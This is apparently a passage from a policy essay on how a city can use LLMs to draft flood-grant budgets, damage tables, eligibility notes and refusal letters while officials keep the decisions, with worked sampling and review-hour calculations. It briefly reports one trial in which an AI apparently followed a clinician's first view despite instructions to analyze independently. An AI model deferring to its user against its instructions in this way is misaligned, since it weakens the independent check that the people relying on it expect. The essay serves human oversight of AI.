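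The typology also gives agencies a reason to read the research cautiously. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 55% didn't give enough detail to identify the type of system they studied, and that none studied agentic systems.

### Where the tests conflict

The proposals mostly agree that the LLM's reasons in the letter are claims that need checking, either one by one or by testing the system. They agree much less about who should come first when the city can't afford to help every house that qualifies. The US contractor rule on discretion, which predates LLMs, gives the clearest answer.

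| Test | Refusing one homeowner | Choosing who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Use AI for the map, not for missing evidence | Very little to check |
| Canada's directive | Covers the draft, and the score sets the human role | Doesn't apply |
| CRAFT | Name a person, check sources, disclose | Name a person, check sources, disclose |
| Typology | Put the map rule in ordinary software | Put the ranking in ordinary software |
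| US rule on discretion | Reserved if the caseworker could lawfully have approved | Reserved |

Ascher's test works poorly for priorities, which, like the drainage report's discount rate, have no correct answer to check against. The discretion rule doesn't account for whether anyone can check the output. It would let the city rely on an LLM's summary of 1,200 damage reports that nobody has time to check, because summarizing them commits the city to nothing. Canada's scoring conflicts with the discretion rule on small decisions because it lets a Level I system make a discretionary choice without human involvement.

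The tests work better in sequence. The city can first identify the steps that require a choice between lawful outcomes and have an official make those choices before anything is drafted. For the remaining steps, it can compare the effort of checking a draft with the effort of doing the work, then limit the number of drafts to what its reviewers can handle. Canada's score would still help the city decide how much testing a system needs.

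### The flood grants, from budget to minutes

The city receives 800 applications. It finds 500 eligible but can fund only 280 at first because it holds back $200,000 for people who win on appeal.

| Step | What AI may draft | What an official settles first | What staff can check by sample | Named official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | Calculations and explanation | The total, the appeal reserve and the expected dropout rate | Nothing; she checks every assumption | Finance director |
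| Damage data | A table of dates, water depths and repair bills | What counts as damage and how to measure it | Entries, against the original reports | Flood program manager |
| Eligibility | A list of missing papers and unusual circumstances | How to treat doubtful cases, such as inherited houses without deeds | Files in which the LLM flagged nothing | Eligibility supervisor |
| Awards | Letters, after ordinary software ranks the applicants | The ranking criteria, by council vote | Wording, once software has matched every name and amount | Chair of the grants committee |
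| Refusals | The letter | The outcome and the main reason | Only refusals that follow from the ranking | Caseworker |
| Minutes | Motions, votes and who said what | The council's reasons, which it adopts itself | Summaries of discussion, against the recording | City clerk |

An LLM doing the seemingly simple division for the budget line might assume that one in ten grant winners will drop out, and so promise 311 grants with money for 280. If nobody drops out, the city will be $310,000 short. The finance director has to decide how much of that risk to take.

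The choice of damage measure partly determines which applicants win. Suppose a flood does $40,000 of damage to an $800,000 house and $15,000 to one worth $120,000. The expensive house ranks higher by dollar damage, but the cheaper one ranks higher by share of value lost (12.5% against 5%). An LLM that fills in a "severity" column has to use some measure, so the program manager should choose it beforehand. The council should also fix its ranking criteria before applications open, so that nobody can pick them knowing who would benefit.

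Sampling works well for the damage table. If 3% of the entries were wrong, a random check of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean sample suggests an error rate below about 3%. That could still mean up to about 36 wrong entries out of 1,200, which is acceptable for a map of which streets flood. For summaries of public comments, Ascher suggests that an agency run the LLM on past rulemakings and compare the results with its own analysis. The city could do the same with last year's grant files.

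Sampling protects individuals much less well. If one of 200 refusals is wrong, checking 50 at random will miss it three times out of four. The city therefore varies its review with the reason for refusal.

| Reason for refusal | Letters | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner has already had a grant | 100 | Look up each one, 2 minutes | 3 |
| No evidence of flood risk | 200 | Read every file, 30 minutes | 100 |
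| Too low in the ranking | 220 | Read 70 files, 30 minutes | 35 |
| Total | 520 | | 138 |

The 70 files are the 40 just below the cutoff, where a small scoring mistake could change the result, and 30 others chosen at random. Reviewing them takes about three and a half weeks at 40 hours of review time a week. If the council wants every letter out within two weeks, it has to pay for another 58 hours of review or accept that some files will go unread. The LLM saves caseworkers the time they would spend writing refusals, but very little of the time they spend deciding whether to refuse.

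### Keeping the official's judgment independent

Before opening a draft refusal, the caseworker records the outcome she expects and her main reason in a line or two. This may not protect her from the draft's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates on their own and later made new ones while seeing an AI's recommendation. In their final answers, they gave their earlier estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's. But the researchers could use the earlier estimates to measure how far the AI had moved the experts.

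She should also keep her note away from the LLM. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI as a second opinion for clinicians, found signs that the AI had followed the clinician's first view despite instructions to analyze the case independently. The evidence is tentative because the researchers noticed this only afterward, but keeping the note in a separate file takes no extra effort.

Marking assumptions means highlighting every figure or inference that doesn't come from a source. The budget draft might read "10% dropout (no source, chosen by ____)," and the city wouldn't publish it until someone had filled in the blank. The best support for this comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to examine the plan's assumptions, some had to answer what-if questions, some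 did both and some did neither. Examining assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Highlighting alone may do less, because those participants had to engage with the assumptions. An LLM can also miss assumptions, so the finance director still has to look for unmarked ones.

Asking an LLM for the opposing case takes little effort, and Ascher recommends having it set out counterarguments before it reaches a conclusion. However, the evidence from related methods is discouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a method called Top-2 on 122 low-confidence questions. Top-2 raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but by only 5 when the AI was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians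 who received a list of possible diagnoses did about as well as those with no AI advice.

These results don't rule the method out, because a list of alternatives isn't a full argument for approving the homeowner's grant. But they do suggest being careful about how the LLM presents its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, raters did significantly worse if they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Help without a verdict did no statistically clear harm. The city could therefore ask the LLM for the evidence on each side, with page numbers and no recommendation.

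A timer alone is a weak way to enforce a minimum review time, because a caseworker can open a file and leave it unread. Limiting the supply of drafts works better. With 40 hours of review time a week and 30 minutes per file, the software would release no more than 80 drafts a week for full-file review, which removes much of the reason to rush. The city can set the time per file by planting errors in old files and timing the reviewers who find them. For decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, Ascher would add a review by senior staff.

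Finally, every refusal letter should include the name and phone number of someone who can change the outcome. British law now comes close to requiring this for some automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a 2025 act allows most decisions made without meaningful human involvement, unless they use especially sensitive personal data, but people must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Critics say this encourages token human involvement, as the word "solely" does in Article 22 of the GDPR. The city can remove that incentive by giving everyone the same way to challenge a decision, however it produced the letter.

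The person on the phone needs the full file, the authority to overrule the caseworker, and a $200,000 reserve, which covers 20 successful appeals. Without the reserve, a homeowner could win her appeal and still get nothing, because the city would have spent the whole budget on other houses.

The city should also record why it reversed each refusal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments log complaints and human overrides, then use them to correct problems. If the city reverses six refusals because it had wrongly rejected applications for inherited houses without deeds, the eligibility supervisor should change the rule and reopen every similar refusal, including those of people who never called.
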